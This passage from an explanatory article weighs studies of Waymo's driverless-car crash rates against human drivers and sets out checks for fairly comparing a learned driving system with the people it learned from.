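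An independent study found a smaller but still large benefit. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of every reported crash and judged whether an ordinary driver would have told the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

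That comparison is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Given the role of chance in that count, the reduction is roughly 59–75%. The reduction in San Francisco was only 35%, whereas Waymo's own data show 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different years and kinds of crash, and they use different human benchmarks. Teoh and colleagues used an average for the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the busier districts where it drives. In Austin, the IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than human drivers', but the sample was small.

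### Did the cars surpass the people they learned from?

These comparisons are good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on the same kinds of road, but much weaker evidence about learning from demonstrations, because the cars do more than copy human drivers. Waymo designs them to obey speed limits, counts simulated driving as part of their experience and lets them request help from remote staff in unusual situations.

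Research by Waymo's engineers also goes well beyond copying. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale found that behaviour cloning could not handle complex situations even with 30 million examples of expert driving, so they added disturbances to the recordings and penalised collisions. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) combined imitation with reinforcement learning in simulation. Both papers describe research systems, so they don't show how much of the taxis' safety comes from human recordings, simulation or fixed rules.

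The benchmark is also wrong for this purpose because it includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, whom no company would choose as demonstrators. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States. A perfect copy of sober, attentive drivers could therefore be much safer than the average driver without being safer than anyone it learned from. Waymo compares its system in simulation with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. It can't calculate a real crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while unimpaired and watching the road.

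### Checks for a fair comparison

A developer who wants to show that a learner is safer than its own demonstrators needs to make several checks.

- The learner and the demonstrators should face the same situations, ideally assigned by chance. Electrek points out that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human crashes. Waymo can't adjust its benchmark for the time of day either, although crash rates are higher late at night.
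- They should have equally good equipment, or the comparison should allow for the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, so better cars explain little of that gap.
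- Both sides should count the same harms. Teoh and colleagues judged that people would have reported only 22% of the driverless crashes in their sample to the police. Comparing all of those crashes with police records would make driverless cars look more than four times as dangerous as they are.
- The count should include refusals and handovers. Suppose operators have ten unsafe events in 10,000 trips, five of them on the hardest 500. A learner that hands those 500 trips back to people and is no safer on the rest will have about 5.3 events per 10,000 trips, and will look 47% safer.
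- The count should also include harm that the learner causes indirectly. Waymo's comparison includes crashes in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars, but leaves out any crash in which its car isn't touched. If two drivers swerve around a stopped taxi and hit each other, that crash doesn't count.
- The evidence should apply to the version in use. Waymo pools all its software releases to get enough miles, so a dangerous new release could hide for some time behind the good record of earlier ones.
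- Some tests should take place outside the training conditions. None of the cities in Waymo's data gets much snow, for example. In medicine, independent researchers tested a widely used sepsis alert, the Epic Sepsis Model, and found that it caught only 33% of cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct.
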